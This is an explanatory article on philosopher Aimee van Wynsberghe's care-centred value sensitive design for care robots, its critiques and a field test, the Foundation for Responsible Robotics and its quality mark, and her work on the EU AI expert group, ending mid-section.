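# Aimee van Wynsberghe's work on care robots, responsible robotics and sustainable AI

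## Who Aimee van Wynsberghe is and the ideas she starts from

Aimee van Wynsberghe is a Canadian philosopher of technology who holds the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Applied Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bonn. She became known for four pieces of work. She devised a method for designing care robots, which take part in activities such as lifting, bathing or feeding a patient. She and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics (FRR), a Dutch non-profit that later developed a quality mark for robots. She sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In 2021 she proposed "Sustainable AI", a term that covers both the use of AI for environmental and social goals and the environmental and social harms of AI itself.

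### Career

She did most of this work outside Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where she spent about four years, although commentators often credit all of it to the university.

She took a degree in cell biology at the University of Western Ontario in 2006 and began her career working with surgical robots at CSTAR, a Canadian research centre, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Aimee van Wynsberghe*. She then earned master's degrees in applied ethics (Leuven, 2007) and bioethics (the European Erasmus Mundus programme, 2008). She received her doctorate from the University of Twente in 2012, and her care robot method comes from her thesis, *Designing robots with care*. She stayed at Twente as a postdoctoral researcher until 2014 and then as an assistant professor until 2017. The FRR dates from 2015. That year she was also a visiting fellow at the University of Washington's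 Information School and won a personal grant of €250,000 from the Dutch research council.

She then went to Delft, where she was an assistant professor from 2017 and an associate professor from 2020, and directed an AI lab from 2019 to 2021. She served on the HLEG from 2018 to 2020, while she was at Delft. The University of Bonn's page *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* and the Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a profile by Germany's national academy of sciences, both list her as a rapporteur of the group. The Sustainable AI paper appeared under her Bonn affiliation in February 2021, a month after she took up her post there. Some of the thinking must be older, since the University of Bonn named sustainable AI as one of her research aims when it announced her appointment in 2020.

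The Bonn professorship was a five-year appointment from January 2021, with €3.5 million to start a laboratory, according to Western News, her first university's news service. Bonn still lists her in the post. She directs the university's Institute for Science and Ethics, founded its Sustainable AI Lab and remains chair of the FRR. She is also founding editor of the journal *AI and Ethics*. The Leopoldina elected her a member in 2025. That year she also joined the German environment ministry's expert group on AI and sustainability, which the Hertie School's *Lynn Kaack advises federal officials on AI and sustainability* (2026) describes as an international panel of five.

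The Dutch setting probably explains some of the confusion over credit and much of the method. Twente and Delft, along with Eindhoven and Wageningen, share a research centre, the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, whose founding scientific director was Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft. One of the centre's standing questions, set out in 4TU.Ethics' *Teaching by our members*, is how to make new technologies express public values. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, van den Hoven calls the general answer "front loading of ethics", which means bringing moral values into research, design and production while changes can still be made.

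### Value sensitive design and the objection to it

The best-known version of that idea is value sensitive design (VSD), an approach that brings ethical values into the design of a technology from the start instead of judging the finished product. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it in the 1990s, based on the claim that technology is not morally neutral. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) adopt this claim in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* They hold that computer systems promote some values and demote others, so values belong among the requirements a good design has to meet.

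*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* divides VSD into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. For a doorbell with a camera, the conceptual investigation identifies the direct stakeholders (the householder who installs it) and the indirect ones (neighbours and couriers who don't use it but are filmed), and works out what privacy means for each. In the empirical investigation, the designers interview and survey these people and test prototypes with them. In the technical investigation, they examine whether the device has to store footage, how wide its lens needs to be, and which design options protect privacy or erode it. They may repeat all three investigations several times as they learn more.

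Suppose the householders value a view of the whole street and the neighbours value not being filmed. VSD gives designers good tools for discovering this conflict but very little help in resolving it. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD leaves the concept of a value undetermined and has no explicit ethical theory for handling trade-offs. She also argued that it risks sliding from what people do value to what they ought to value, a version of the naturalistic fallacy. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* repeats the objection and adds that VSD practitioners can obscure their own voice in the process and so claim an unsupported moral authority.

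VSD does list values, thirteen by the count in van Wynsberghe's lecture *Understanding the complexity of care in context*. But the list neither justifies the values nor ranks them. In 2026, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* still described VSD as poorly equipped to separate defensible ethical values from user preferences.

Van Wynsberghe accepts the objection and builds on it. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), she keeps the procedures of VSD and takes the values from care ethics, which is meant to supply the missing foundation. She also concedes that another theory, a duty-based one or consequentialism, could in principle do the same job, so the choice of care ethics needs its own argument. She argues mostly that care ethics fits the setting, because it already has a place in healthcare and its subject is relationships between carers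 and the people they look after. This gives a designer who would rather start from patients' rights no strong reason to switch. By contrast, in Delft's own variant of VSD, as Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes it, designers scrutinise whether what stakeholders value is morally acceptable, without committing themselves in advance to one ethical tradition.

### Tronto's four stages of care

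Care ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities instead of general duties or the sum of consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it as a distinct theory to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s, who both accused traditional moral theory of male bias. Van Wynsberghe draws most on the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who treats care as work that people do more than as a feeling they have. Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly. As Tronto (2010) restates their definition in *Creating Caring Institutions*, care includes "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'".

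Dividing care into four stages makes this wide definition usable, because each stage has a moral element that we can use to judge whether it has gone well. Tronto (2013) sets out these pairs of stages and moral elements in *Care*, and bathing a patient, van Wynsberghe's example in the Twente lecture, illustrates them well.

Tronto divides care into four stages, which can be illustrated by a man on a surgical ward who cannot wash himself. In *caring about*, somebody notices that he needs a bath, and the moral element is attentiveness. Everyone on the ward can notice this and still assume that the next shift will bathe him. In *caring for*, a particular nurse takes the job on, and the element is responsibility. *Care giving* is the physical work, which requires competence. In the lecture, this covers the temperature of the water, the force of the hand, the soap and the way the nurse positions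 the patient. The nurse also draws the curtains and chats a little, so that he has some privacy and knows what is coming. In *care receiving*, the patient responds and the nurse finds out whether the bath met his need. The element here is responsiveness. If he flinches, for example, the nurse may find a sore that nobody knew about, which is a new need that starts the cycle again.

Tronto insists that competence is a moral matter as well as a technical one, because taking on someone's care and doing it badly fails them. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) points out that different people often handle the stages of care, with some seeing a need, others taking responsibility for it and others doing the work. A hospital's managers, for example, may buy too few monitors and leave the nurses to cope. She also warns of paternalism, where carers assume they know what someone needs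 better than that person does. Needs differ between people and change over time, and she thinks an institution that treats them as fixed will probably do harm.

Van Wynsberghe takes two things from this scheme. One is the care practice, an activity that answers someone's need through interaction between a care giver and a care receiver. Bathing a patient is a practice in this sense and not just a task, because the patient also comes to trust the nurse. In the lecture, van Wynsberghe notes that the patient will need that trust later, when he has to be honest about symptoms or take his medicine. A machine might wash him equally well without building that trust.

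She also starts from four moral elements, which she uses as the values that VSD lacked. In the lecture, she claims that the values in World Health Organization documents, nursing home mission statements and hospital guidelines all fall under these elements or are analogous to them. Patient safety fits easily under competence, but human dignity, which is on the same list, is harder to place, and "analogous to" is loose enough to include almost any value. The four elements are a reasonable place to start when analysing a ward, but the lecture asserts that they are complete without arguing for it.

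Van Wynsberghe often calls the fourth element reciprocity, but her 2016 paper uses "responsiveness" in the diagram of her framework and "reciprocity" in the text. The two words have different implications in hard cases, even if the inconsistency looks like a slip. Tronto's responsiveness largely requires the carer to look again and see whether the need has been met, even if the person cared for is a baby or a comatose patient who cannot say so. Van Wynsberghe's reciprocity requires something of both the carer and the receiver. In the 2016 paper, an activity counts as a care practice only if the receiver acts with the intention of getting the need met. She accepts that infants and comatose patients cannot do this at the time, but stresses that they still need and deserve care. Her definition includes a cow that walks up to a milking robot but excludes an unconscious patient, which makes it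 awkward for healthcare, and Tronto's term avoids this problem.

### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines, so that a robot could work out for itself what it ought to do. Van Wynsberghe's robot ethics instead concerns the designers, users, regulators and policy makers who decide what a robot is like and where it is used.

In *Designing robots with care*, the University of Twente's 2012 notice of her doctorate, van Wynsberghe gave the example of a robot that hands out medicine to a patient who refuses to take it. The robot can offer the pill again, but it is unclear when it should, and it cannot persuade the patient. A machine ethicist might try to program the robot with a rule for weighing the refusal against the danger of a missed dose. Van Wynsberghe would first settle whether a robot should have this job at all, given the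 patient and the setting, and who is responsible if it makes a mistake. She would not approve or reject a robot in general, since the same machine might suit one ward and not another.

In 2016 van Wynsberghe said only that she doubted robots could be moral agents, and argued that the mere appearance of moral agency where people are vulnerable is enough to call for ethical evaluation. Her ideas therefore don't depend on proving that robots can never be moral agents. In 2019 she and Scott Robbins directly challenged the arguments for building such agents in a paper titled *Critiquing the Reasons for Artificial Moral Agents*.

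The line between the two fields is not entirely clear, however. The 2016 paper also considers future robots with enough AI to notice and adjust to a person's changing needs, and van Wynsberghe allows that such a robot may count as a reciprocal partner for the care receiver. But she classes attentiveness and reciprocity as moral elements of care, so a robot could apparently supply these elements without being a moral agent, which sounds odd. The most charitable reading is that the elements belong to the practice as a whole and not to any one participant. That fits her earlier definition of a care practice, quoted in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, in which human and non-human actors together bring about care values. On this reading, a robot can help or hinder a ward in being attentive, while the people who built and deployed the robot remain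 responsible for the result.

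## A method for designing care robots

Care centred value sensitive design (CCVSD) is van Wynsberghe's method for evaluating and designing care robots using values from care ethics. It consists of a framework, which lists what an evaluator has to examine, and a series of steps for applying it. She separates the two because the same framework can be used to evaluate an existing robot or to design a new one.

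### Five components and six steps

Van Wynsberghe gives the framework five components:

- **Context** is the place, such as a particular hospital ward, a nursing home or a private house.
- **Practice** is the activity, such as lifting, feeding or delivering sheets.
- **Actors** are the people and machines involved. A nurse, a patient and a robot make a different case from a patient alone with a robot.
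- **Type of robot** records whether the machine assists people, enables them to do something or replaces them.
- **Manifestation of the moral elements** is how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness appear in what people actually do.

In the Twente lecture, van Wynsberghe adds that a value's meaning and priority depend on the context and the practice. Competence in feeding, for example, includes keeping to a pace the patient can swallow at, a requirement that does not arise when delivering sheets.

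The lecture has three steps: describe the practice, describe the robot, and describe the practice again with the robot in it. The 2016 paper has six:

1. The researcher visits the place, reads the relevant literature and describes the practice without the robot.
2. The researcher works out how each moral element appears in the practice, who has which role and responsibility, and how the practice connects with others.
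3. The researcher describes the robot's appearance, its capabilities and how much human input it needs. If there is no prototype yet, the design team can speculate about what the robot should be able to do.
4. The researcher describes the same practice with the robot in it, preferably after watching it in use. Each prototype gets a separate scenario.
5. The researcher compares the scenarios, looking at roles and responsibilities, relationships between people, new interactions with the robot and the care values.
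6. The researcher recommends changes to the design, the way an institution uses the robot, or policy.

The recommendations can achieve more early in development, when a team can still change the whole interface or the robot's level of autonomy. Later, the team can often make only small adjustments to hardware or software, and the recommendations focus more on how to use and regulate the robot.

### Lifting a patient with RI-MAN or HAL

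Van Wynsberghe works through the example of lifting someone in a nursing home that already uses a mechanical lift. The nurse operates the lift by remote control and doesn't touch the patient. The two can't make eye contact either, because the patient hangs quite high up and the nurse is watching the remote control.

She then considers two robots. RI-MAN, from Japan's RIKEN institute, lifts people autonomously and replaces the nurse in the task. HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), from Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton the nurse wears to take some of the weight. The table shows what happens to each moral element.

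| Moral element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse may be attending to the remote control instead of the patient | Passes to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |
| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and lift | Passes to the robot | Shared by nurse and exoskeleton |
| Competence | The lift gets the angle, speed and duration right but has no social skill | Passes to the robot | Shared by nurse and exoskeleton |
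| Reciprocity | The nurse judges whether and when the lifting is complete | Passes to the robot | Shared by nurse and patient |

Van Wynsberghe judges HAL to be ethically sound in hospitals and nursing homes, where patients and carers need to build trust. With RI-MAN, the patient gets no human touch, eye contact or conversation, and learns to trust the robot instead of the nurse. She suggests that RI-MAN might still suit a private home.

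RIKEN also developed RIBA. *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA* (Mukai, Hirano and colleagues, 2011) presents it as a nursing assistant with tactile sensors. RIBA would deserve the same verdict as RI-MAN only if it worked without a nurse.

The verdict depends heavily on trust, for which there is little evidence. In the lecture, van Wynsberghe asks whether a patient who is used to RI-MAN will later trust a human carer, but she offers no data. The verdict also depends on the practice the robot is compared with. HAL does well partly because the mechanical lift had already removed touch and eye contact. In a nursing home where staff lifted people by hand, HAL would do little for attentiveness, and the main argument for it would be that it spares the nurses' backs. Van Wynsberghe's second step sensibly requires the researcher to describe the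 practice as it is, including its faults, but this means that almost any robot will look good in a badly run home.

### Designing a robot from the start

HAL and RI-MAN are examples of retrospective use, where the robot already exists and the researcher identifies the practice in which it will be used. In prospective use, the team starts from a practice where help is needed and designs a robot for it. Van Wynsberghe's example in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (2013) is the "wee-bot", a proposed robot that would collect and test urine samples from children with cancer.

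Nurses collect these samples to check for toxins from chemotherapy, which can pass through the skin, and they often have no time to put on protective clothing. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* describes how the wee-bot would spare them this risk while keeping them involved in the child's care. The robot travels to the room by itself but cannot continue until a nurse confirms that he or she is there. It then takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, never from the child's body, and returns to the nurse. The nurse decides whether the robot should take the sample to the laboratory or analyze it and send the results to the oncologist.

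The stops for confirmation are the ethical part of the design because they keep the nurse present and accountable. An engineer who cared only about speed would remove them. The example shows that CCVSD can produce specific design requirements, but it can't show that they improve care, because the wee-bot is hypothetical.

Some robots, such as a machine that guides an elderly person around a supermarket, create a new practice. The evaluator then has no earlier scenario to compare it with, so they can only judge it by the four moral elements.

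### Which robots the method covers

CCVSD applies only when a robot becomes part of a care practice. For a practice to count as care, van Wynsberghe requires that it respond to someone's need and that this person intentionally take part in a reciprocal interaction with the care giver.

A need is something a person can't survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so a robot bartender isn't a care robot. A care robot can meet a need itself or help a nurse to meet it. Van Wynsberghe doesn't commit to any theory of well-being, so entertainment could count as a need. A robot that dances for an audience still doesn't qualify, because it performs the same way whatever the spectators need. A home robot that plays games and responds to its user can qualify.

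A milking robot qualifies because the cow walks up to it to relieve her swollen udder. A vegetable-picking robot doesn't qualify, because a tomato cannot intend to show that it is ripe. Robots that wash windows, weed, vacuum or do assembly work fail for the same reason. The sorting isn't entirely consistent, because her list of robots that are ready for evaluation includes Domino's pizza delivery robot, even though most people who order a pizza could be well without it.

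If a robot passes, the evaluator considers how it affects reciprocity. A robot that replaces a waiter eliminates the exchange between waiter and customer, while one that helps them communicate faster may improve it. Designers who use the method prospectively should aim to preserve or strengthen reciprocity between people.

The demand for intention excludes infants and coma patients, although they need care. Van Wynsberghe says that evaluators should not use CCVSD where a condition fails, so a robot that turns unconscious patients to prevent pressure sores would fall outside a method she designed for hospitals. She also requires less of the cow than of people. The cow only has to walk to the machine, whereas her model human receiver "knowingly" tells the carer that he or she has had enough to eat. A hungry baby who turns towards a bottle seems to do about as much as the cow.

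Her best defence is that these people may have been capable of reciprocity in the past or may become capable of it. An evaluator could then treat the whole relationship as reciprocal even if a single feeding is not. This covers most infants and many coma patients, but not someone who will never be able to respond intentionally. Allowing a parent or nurse to interpret the patient's needs would cover everyone, and her framework already allows family members to be actors. But van Wynsberghe would have to drop the rule that the person in need must act intentionally.

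### When to use a robot at all

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add the nature-of-activities approach, a way of deciding which parts of care a robot may take over. A goal-directed activity, usually including driving somewhere, aims at a result outside itself. In a practice-oriented activity, such as reading a novel or seeing friends, much of the point is in doing it. Most care is both. Lifting a patient is goal-directed if the aim is only to get them safely into a wheelchair, and practice-oriented if the nurse also uses it to check their condition and build trust. They argue that a robot may take over the goal-directed part as long as people keep the rest. This is easy with urine samples, because collecting the sample is physically separate from seeing the child, but in lifting the same movement serves both purposes. They think both descriptions of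 lifting are legitimate and would generally let the patient choose, although a nursing home cannot follow every preference.

This softens the verdict on RI-MAN, since a resident who dislikes being handled by people has a good reason to prefer it. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also recognise that patients could lose any real choice because machines may be cheaper than staff, so they want political and economic safeguards for patients who refuse robots. It is harder to decide which descriptions of a task are legitimate, since a manager who wants to cut staff could describe almost any task as goal-directed.

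### Objections and extensions

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, object that van Wynsberghe's approach lacks principles. They treat it as a way of programming a robot to behave morally, and point out that care ethics relies on empathy, which robots don't have. Since a robot has no character to guide it either, they would give it two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. Autonomy here means acting on one's own will while respecting other people's ability to do the same. Vulnerability means that everyone depends on others, whether or not they are ill. Neither principle outranks the other. The robot would also learn from people's approval and disapproval.

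The best reply is that van Wynsberghe is doing robot ethics, not machine ethics, so her method guides people rather than the robot's reasoning. HAL doesn't need empathy, because the nurse wearing it can supply that. The reply is weaker for the future robots she imagines as reciprocal partners, since a nurse may not be present.

The two principles don't give much guidance either. If a frail patient refuses to leave her bed and is developing pressure sores, autonomy and vulnerability support opposite actions, and Pirni and colleagues rule out giving either one priority. They do have a point about autonomy, which is not among the four moral elements. The 2015 paper largely concedes this by including autonomy as a value that care ethics has tended to downplay.

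The same five researchers, with Steven Umbrello as first author, extend the method in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (2021). They combine the values of care with values specific to AI and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are global targets on matters such as health and inequality. They credit van Wynsberghe with linking an ethical framework to design, whereas earlier work had focused on patients' autonomy and vulnerability or on carers and standards of care.

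One could reply on her behalf that needs differ from person to person and keep changing, so global targets are of little help to a designer working out how one resident wants to be washed. In her second step, the researcher already traces how a practice fits into a wider process, and could consider social concerns there without a longer list of values. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes a narrower addition, that evaluators also consider emotional labour and exploitation.

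More values also mean more conflicts, and CCVSD is already weak at resolving these. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, the method seems to rely on the moral elements and close attention to context to settle any conflict. For example, a robot might lift a patient more safely than a nurse would but leave the patient feeling ignored. Comparing the scenarios will reveal this conflict, but none of the six steps determines whether safety or attentiveness should take priority. Van Wynsberghe calls roles, relationships and responsibilities a starting point, after which someone still has to weigh consequences and duties.

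### Trying the method in practice

In 2016 van Wynsberghe left the systematic evaluation of service robots to future work, and there is still little evidence from practice. In *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024) combined field studies in the care sector with speculative design, using short imagined scenes to develop design considerations for care robots. They attribute robots' limited practical success in care to the way people design them as well as to technical limits.

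*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a master's thesis from TU Delft, tested CCVSD more directly by applying it at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics company. The task was to make a PAL Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms, move considerately through the corridors of hospitals and care homes. Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and carers before development and, according to the thesis, showed the results to 20 evaluators afterwards.

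The interviews showed that engineers and carers used the same words for different things. Nurses took attentiveness to mean reading a patient's body, while engineers took it to mean a sensor detecting something. Nurses thought a responsive robot would make patients feel heard, while engineers thought of status lights and button clicks. One nurse preferred "care with the coffee included", which an engineer called nice to have but secondary. Landuyt lists responsiveness and reciprocity as separate values, although van Wynsberghe uses both words for one moral element. Some of the contrast may come from how Landuyt collected the answers. The four engineers at the company had structured conversations of 45 to 60 minutes, while much of the carers' material came from another project's interviews and from questions asked on the spot.

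Landuyt's second finding is that CCVSD gives no guidance for the coding, simulation and prototyping that happen between step 3, where the researcher describes the robot, and step 4, where the researcher evaluates it in use. One engineer said that the framework offered little help with everyday development choices. Some of those choices are ethical, as in the navigation software Landuyt adapted. The program, called social momentum, makes a robot signal early on which side it will pass someone. Its code gave a fixed weight of 11 to keeping to that side and 2 to progress towards the destination. Landuyt takes this to mean that the program weighted politeness 5.5 times as heavily as efficiency. The two terms measure different things, so their weights can't be compared that precisely, but somebody did make an ethical trade-off in the code without presenting it as one.

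To fill the gap, Landuyt chose three values (responsiveness, attentiveness and justice) and translated each into a norm and then into a technical requirement. Responsiveness, for instance, required the robot to move in ways people could predict. The Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives bystanders no warning, so Landuyt made it turn before moving.

Landuyt also criticises the method as linear, which is unfair to the 2016 paper. Van Wynsberghe says there that the steps may be iterative and that a team can finish all six, then repeat steps 3 to 6 with a new prototype. The complaint about missing engineering guidance still holds, because a team can repeat the steps and still not know how to turn attentiveness into code.

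Third, people judged the same behaviour differently in different settings. Evaluators watched paired videos of a robot running either Nav2, a standard navigation program, or social momentum. Landuyt reports that hospital staff preferred Nav2 because it was predictable, while people in elderly care homes preferred social momentum and saw the robot's stopping and waiting under Nav2 as a lack of reciprocity. Nearly everyone chose social momentum in an emergency scene with a rushing nurse.

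The figures in the thesis's appendix support this only weakly. The appendix is supposed to list the choices of all 20 evaluators but lists only 16, of whom seven came from elderly care homes and six from hospitals.

| Scene | Care home evaluators choosing social momentum | Hospital evaluators choosing social momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Narrow passage | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
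| Emergency | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

Most care home evaluators therefore preferred Nav2 in both everyday scenes. The four missing answers could reverse this result for the hallway but not for the narrow passage. The evaluators' comments are better evidence of a difference than their choices are.

Landuyt concludes that no single navigation style suits every institution and that van Wynsberghe's scenario comparison wrongly assumes a stable context. But context is the first component of her framework, so a hospital and a care home would get separate evaluations from the start. A real difference between the settings would support that part of her method. Landuyt's recommendations for the two settings are also inconsistent. In one passage, Landuyt advises designers to let the robot pass close to obstacles in hospitals and stay well away from them in care homes, but in another, Landuyt recommends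 the reverse.

The trial has other limits, most of which Landuyt acknowledges. It took place at one company, where Landuyt worked alongside the engineers, which may partly explain their interest in the new tools. The simulated people followed fixed paths and never reacted to the robot, so the simulation could not test reciprocity. Nav2 could plan around walls and dead ends, which social momentum handled poorly, so the comparison between the two programs was uneven. The robot only had to move through corridors without touching anyone, so the trial did not test lifting, van Wynsberghe's own example.

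## The Foundation for Responsible Robotics and the EU expert group

Companies and hospitals don't have to accept the recommendations an evaluator makes using CCVSD, and van Wynsberghe wanted more influence than that. She told the science journalist Caroline Ring in *Why Robotics Needs Responsibility* that so many robots were already on the market that academic research alone didn't feel like enough. She tried to reach companies and the public through the FRR, and governments through the HLEG.

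### The launch of the FRR

Van Wynsberghe and Noel Sharkey launched the FRR in London on 11 December 2015, with van Wynsberghe as president and Sharkey as chair of the executive board. According to the Science Media Centre's *media launch of Foundation for Responsible Robotics*, 25 technology scholars formed the foundation.

Parkin (2015) reported in *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy* that the founders were worried about jobs, rights and weak policy. A month earlier, the Bank of England's chief economist had said that new technologies could replace up to 15 million jobs. Sharkey said the public needed to know that developers would respect their human rights and freedom of choice. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, complained that the British government's robotics strategy proposed massive investment without any commission on the dangers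 to citizens' rights.

The founders were not hostile to robots. Noel Sharkey argued that early mistakes could set the field back many years, which gave robot makers their own reason to cooperate. Unemployment was probably the most newsworthy of the three worries, but neither of the FRR's first two consultation reports was about jobs.

The first of these reports, *Our Sexual Future with Robots* (2017), put questions about sex robots to scholars in order to start a public discussion about regulation. The second, in 2018, covered humanitarian uses of drones. Van Wynsberghe told Ring that the sex robot report drew hundreds of thousands of responses, though she didn't explain what she counted as a response. The FRR also declared it unethical to experiment with childlike sex robots. She said the foundation worked with a US senator on the CREEPER Act, a bill against such robots, but its sponsor,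 Dan Donovan, was a member of the House of Representatives. The House passed the bill in 2018, but it never became law.

### Why responsibility stays with people

The FRR defines responsible robotics as the responsible design, development, use, implementation and regulation of robotics in society. This definition is circular, so its meaning depends largely on two clarifications that van Wynsberghe and Sharkey (2020) add in *Special issue on Responsible Robotics*. They chose the word "robotics" over "robot" to cover the whole practice, including how people discard old machines and why designers make a robot look male or female. They also hold that responsibility "must always land at the feet of the humans involved".

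Van Wynsberghe and Sharkey deliberately avoid the metaphysics of machine agency and present their claims as open to debate. They argue that a robot is a product of human decisions, because people choose its materials, the kind of intelligence it has and how it will acquire that intelligence. The people who made those decisions must therefore answer for the consequences.

But choosing how a robot learns is different from choosing what it learns. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot learns over months in the corridors that it can save time by passing close behind people who are standing still. A patient steps back and falls over it. The engineers tested the robot properly and could not have predicted this habit, and the hospital followed all the instructions. People made every choice behind the robot, but it doesn't seem fair to blame any of them for the fall.

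The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Liu and Zawieska see a similar problem in robotics as a whole in *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime* (2020). They support addressing responsibility at every stage of a robot's development, but argue that a lack of responsibility is inherent in the technology and could cause that effort to fail.

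Van Wynsberghe addresses the responsibility gap in her chapter "Responsible Robotics and Responsibility Attribution", published in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2021), edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues. She draws on two replies from other scholars. The first is that engineers have a professional responsibility for artificial agents even when they can't control them. The second, from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, is that a gap would open only if people decided to create, release and accept machines that nobody could understand or control. On this view, whoever decided to let a robot that was still learning move among patients can be asked to justify that decision.

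This is a good answer to a reckless company. It works less well if the hospital had good reason to accept a small, unpredictable risk, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug with rare side effects. Somebody should then explain the accident to the patient, and perhaps pay compensation, but it doesn't follow that anyone deserves blame.

Van Wynsberghe separates backward-looking responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for past actions, from forward-looking responsibility, which includes the duty to prevent harm. She also separates both from accountability, which means owing somebody an explanation. Her chapter is mostly about forward-looking responsibility, so we can use it to work out who should have tried to prevent the fall, but not whether anyone is to blame if they all did their duty. That second question is harder to answer because she treats individuals, not organisations as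 a whole, as the bearers of moral responsibility, so she can't simply blame the company when none of its employees did anything wrong.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

The practical part of the chapter starts from a 2009 proposal by the roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods. They wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots with three laws that give people more of the responsibility. One of these laws forbids deploying a robot unless the humans and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

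Van Wynsberghe admires the shift but thinks laws of this kind are incomplete. So many people help to develop a robot that it can be impossible to say who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The laws also focus on the interaction between a robot and its user, but robots also have wider effects. Surgical robots, for instance, have changed how medical students train and how hospitals spend money. A company could also sincerely accept all three laws and still do nothing, because it had never assigned anyone to work on ethics.

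She therefore proposes a two-phase procedure. An organisation first identifies the ethical issues, using CCVSD for a care robot or a more general assessment for other machines. It then assigns each issue to someone based on the type of robot, its stage of development, the sector where it will be used and how it is acquired.

With the da Vinci surgical robot, for example, the manufacturer is responsible for choosing materials and meeting technical standards, the distributor for safe delivery, and the hospital's administrators for safety protocols and training. How people acquire a robot matters most in her example of electronic waste. If a university laboratory buys a ready-made robot and there is no greener model, she holds the industry responsible for the waste. Once a sustainable alternative exists, the researchers become responsible for buying it.

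Van Wynsberghe acknowledges two limits. The procedure assumes that the robot should be built. A babysitting robot could meet every standard and have a clear chain of responsibility, yet still weaken the bond between parents and children. The procedure also doesn't determine who assigns the responsibilities or enforces them, which she leaves to policy makers. This is a serious omission, because a manufacturer and a hospital that disagree about who should pay for training can each use the framework to assign that responsibility to the other.

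### The quality mark

The FRR used the quality mark to try to give companies a commercial reason to take on these responsibilities. Van Wynsberghe had Fairtrade in mind as a model by November 2017, when she told Wright, "What Fairtrade did for coffee, we aim to do for robotics" (*A robot is a sophisticated toaster*, 2017). The FRR announced the mark with the professional services firm Deloitte in 2018. According to Consultancy.eu's *Deloitte launches certified quality mark for AI and Robotics* (2018), Deloitte's Dutch arm initiated the partnership and hoped to make the mark a European certification and then a global one.

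The technology news site Verdict reported that the FRR, in partnership with Deloitte, would rate each product out of three. The rating would appear on a small sticker on the robot and on the websites marketing it. The criteria included environmental protection, sustainability, the treatment of workers, safety and security. The announcement carried by RoboValley, a Dutch robotics network, also listed integrity, ethical design, societal impact and human rights.

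Other descriptions of the mark differ. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics' *Don't let AI and robot companies take away your rights*, a petition asking companies to join, names six values: safety, security, transparency, accountability, sustainability and privacy. The OECD's *FRR Quality Mark for (AI Based) Robotics*, an undated entry in a catalogue of AI tools, adds fairness and describes assessment by an independent group of outside experts. Neither list mentions the treatment of workers, which is odd for a scheme modelled on Fairtrade. None of these descriptions explains how a product would earn one point instead of three.

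The change of assessor matters because the petition promises scrutiny by people "without vested interests". Under the original plan, the FRR and Deloitte would also have helped companies to "build a pathway for responsible innovation", so they would have advised the companies they rated. An outside panel would largely solve that problem. Van Wynsberghe's CV at the University of Bonn lists two roles at Deloitte, as a digital ethics content expert from 2019 to 2020 and as a fellow of its Centre for the Edge from 2019 to 2021. It isn't clear from the CV whether either role involved the mark.

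A sticker also fits poorly with CCVSD, which evaluates a robot in a particular setting, because the sticker stays on the robot when the setting changes. A mark could avoid this problem by certifying how a company works, for example whether it tests for safety and plans for recycling. She told Ring that the project was looking at both procedures and products. A mark for procedures would be easier to defend, but it would do little to help a nursing home decide whether to buy the robot.

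The mark does not seem to have got beyond its pilot. When the FRR announced it, no manufacturer had officially signed up, though some companies were lined up for case studies, according to TechRadar's *Certification for AI technology could soon be a reality*. Sharkey hoped to have it running within a year. In 2020 van Wynsberghe and Sharkey wrote that the FRR had "developed and piloted" the mark, but they named no product that carried it. The OECD entry still describes a pilot and records no use cases, though the entry may be old and companies may have used the mark without submitting a case. The petition attracted only 214 supporters, so there is little sign of the consumer demand that made Fairtrade work. Van Wynsberghe was still listed as the FRR's president in June 2023, which is only weak evidence that the foundation is still active.

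### The expert group and its guidelines

The HLEG had a more direct route to policy. The European Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018 from universities, civil society and industry. They included van Wynsberghe and her Delft colleague Virginia Dignum (TU Delft, *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group*). The group was to advise on AI policy and on ethical, legal and social issues. It also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum whose members commented in detail on its drafts.

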